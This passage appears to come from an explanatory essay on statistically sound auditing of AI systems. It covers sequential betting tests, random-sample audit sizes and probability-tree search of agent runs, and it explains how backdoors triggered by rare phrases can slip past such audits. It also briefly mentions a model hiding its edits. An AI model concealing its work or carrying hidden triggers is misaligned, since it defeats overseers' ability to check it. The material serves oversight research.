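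The false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% because nobody can make money on average from bets that are fair or worse, however they choose their bets or decide when to stop. Suppose every auditor of a sound system stops on reaching $20. If more than one in 20 got there, the auditors would have more on average than the $1 they each started with, which is impossible. The auditor can therefore switch to another group after any result, check the total after every case, and stop at any time. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also recommends this kind of evidence for sequential testing, because results from different times can be multiplied together and remain valid.

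The auditor must still draw each case at random from the chosen group, because picking the hardest examples would bias the bet against the system. If a language model writes the test cases, the conclusion applies to the mix of cases it writes, which may differ from what users send.

### What passing such an audit means

Zhou and colleagues test two competing hypotheses. The first, about the model, is that no group above a minimum size falls below the required performance. The second, about the auditor's strategy, is that it will have settled on a failing group by case number *m* and will stay on failing groups from then on. The system has a weakness if the first hypothesis is rejected, and it has passed this audit if the second is.

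They prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance before case *m*, since the auditor might still be about to find the weakness. From case *m* onward, the auditor also bets a second pot of money that the answers in the chosen groups will be right. The audit ends when either pot reaches $20. If the second bet is on 95% correct instead of 85%, the system needs 27 right answers in a row to pass, on top of the cases before *m*.

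Passing certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that if any group fails, the strategy eventually finds failing groups and keeps choosing them. The two hypotheses then become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit. This condition is demanding, and no audit of fixed length can fully rely on it. If the strategy is weak, a pass shows only that this auditor found no failures.

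In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers 448 science questions and made it worse at chemistry. Each audit could use up to 250 questions. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a small program after each answer to predict where the next failure would be, found the weakness much more often than strategies fixed in advance, which often passed the faulty system. The fastest decisions took 15 to 25 questions, but the auditor that made them already knew where the weakness was.

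When the simulated system had no weakness, the better auditors needed more questions to pass it, because they kept finding harder groups to test. A second experiment used a real system that extracts 28 kinds of information from clinical notes. This system had many weaknesses, with 11 of the 28 categories below the required 83% accuracy, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the most errors.

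Both experiments defined a weakness as a group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. A backdoor triggered by one rare phrase would fall outside that definition, so the system could pass with the backdoor in place. Auditors don't need an e-process for behaviour that should never happen, such as a model hiding its edits, because a single confirmed case is already a finding.

### What random checks add

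A ranked audit can't estimate how often a system fails overall. Suppose a model fails half the time on one tenth of its tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 5.9%. An auditor who correctly ranks the risky tenth first and tests 50 tasks from it will see about 25 failures. If the ranking is wrong and all 50 tasks come from the other nine tenths, the auditor will probably see one failure or none.

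The correction for skewed samples described earlier doesn't help, because it needs every task to have had some known chance of selection, and a strictly ranked list gives the tasks below the cut-off no chance.

Random sampling avoids this. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that outside auditors interview AI developers' staff to see whether they understand the work AI systems have done for them. They calculate how many randomly chosen pieces of work the auditors would have to examine to find at least one that fails.

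| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table uses the earlier formula for *n* independent sessions, with the same assumptions. For example, if a failure occurs in 25% of sessions, the probability that it occurs in none of 17 sessions is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 0.01. If the auditor noticed only half of the failures, it would take 35 sessions to bring the probability of missing them all below 0.01.

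The same calculation applies when a random sample turns up no failures. If all 17 audits pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 16%. This is a loose bound, but it covers all the work, including kinds that nobody thought risky.

Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some work because it shows warning signs, which matters more when failures are rare, and choose a portion at random so that trends are meaningful. After a preliminary review, auditors could skip an interview unless the work had been randomly selected, because skipping it then would let their judgement influence the random sample.

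Tax authorities have the same two aims. The US Internal Revenue Service wants to find unpaid tax, but it also needs an accurate estimate of how much people underpay overall, to inform policy. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to investigate whether one method of choosing which returns to audit could do both.

Keeping some random checks can reduce the chance of finding a suspected problem by only a little. In the running example, reserving two of the 24 hours for randomly chosen ordinary sessions lowers the best chance of finding one of the four suspected problems from 0.635 to 0.59, even if the random sessions never find any of them. But the auditor has to drop the search for a trigger and fill the time with repeat looks, so this is a poor choice if a trigger is the main worry. The choice would be less stark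 in a longer audit with many short checks.

### Claims based on coverage

Random sampling can still miss a dangerous action that a model takes once in a hundred runs. If the auditor has access to the probabilities of the model's possible next words, they can search its possible runs systematically. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, present a tool called BOA that does this for AI agents. Starting from one prompt, BOA builds a tree of the ways the agent could continue, including the results of its actions, and discards branches that are too unlikely. Another model judges whether each run is safe. The safety score is

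(total probability of the safe runs above the floor) / (total probability of all runs above the floor).

Suppose an agent has a 0.90 chance of one safe run, 0.08 of another, and 0.015 of an unsafe one. The remaining 0.005 consists of many unsafe runs that are each below a floor of 0.01. The score is 0.98/0.995 = 0.985, and the auditor has the unsafe run to show the developer. Ten random runs would miss that particular run 86% of the time. (The real floor depends on length, because any long text is extremely improbable word for word. It is a chosen fraction of the typical probability of a run that long.)

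If the search finishes without finding an unsafe run, the auditor can claim that no run above the floor is unsafe for this prompt and these settings, provided the judge is right. This claim does not depend on a prior. The search order affects only how soon an unsafe run turns up.

Lin and colleagues tried BOA on 72 prompts with four open models, allowing ten minutes per prompt. It found unsafe runs on prompts that had looked safe when the model took the most likely next word each time. On prompts where all four models had passed that test, Llama-3.1 70B had an average score of 0.88. Searches for this model took 190 seconds on average, so one machine could cover about 450 prompts in 24 hours.

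Lin and colleagues define BOA's score by probability, but describe the experimental figure as the share of explored runs that the judge labels safe. Because the search is designed to follow suspicious branches, that share could differ from what users would experience. BOA also counts malformed actions as safe, and if the search runs out of time, it estimates the unexplored branches by sampling.

Even a finished search covers only the prompts the auditor supplies. If none of them contains the phrase needed to trigger a backdoor, the search can finish every tree with a perfect score without activating the backdoor.
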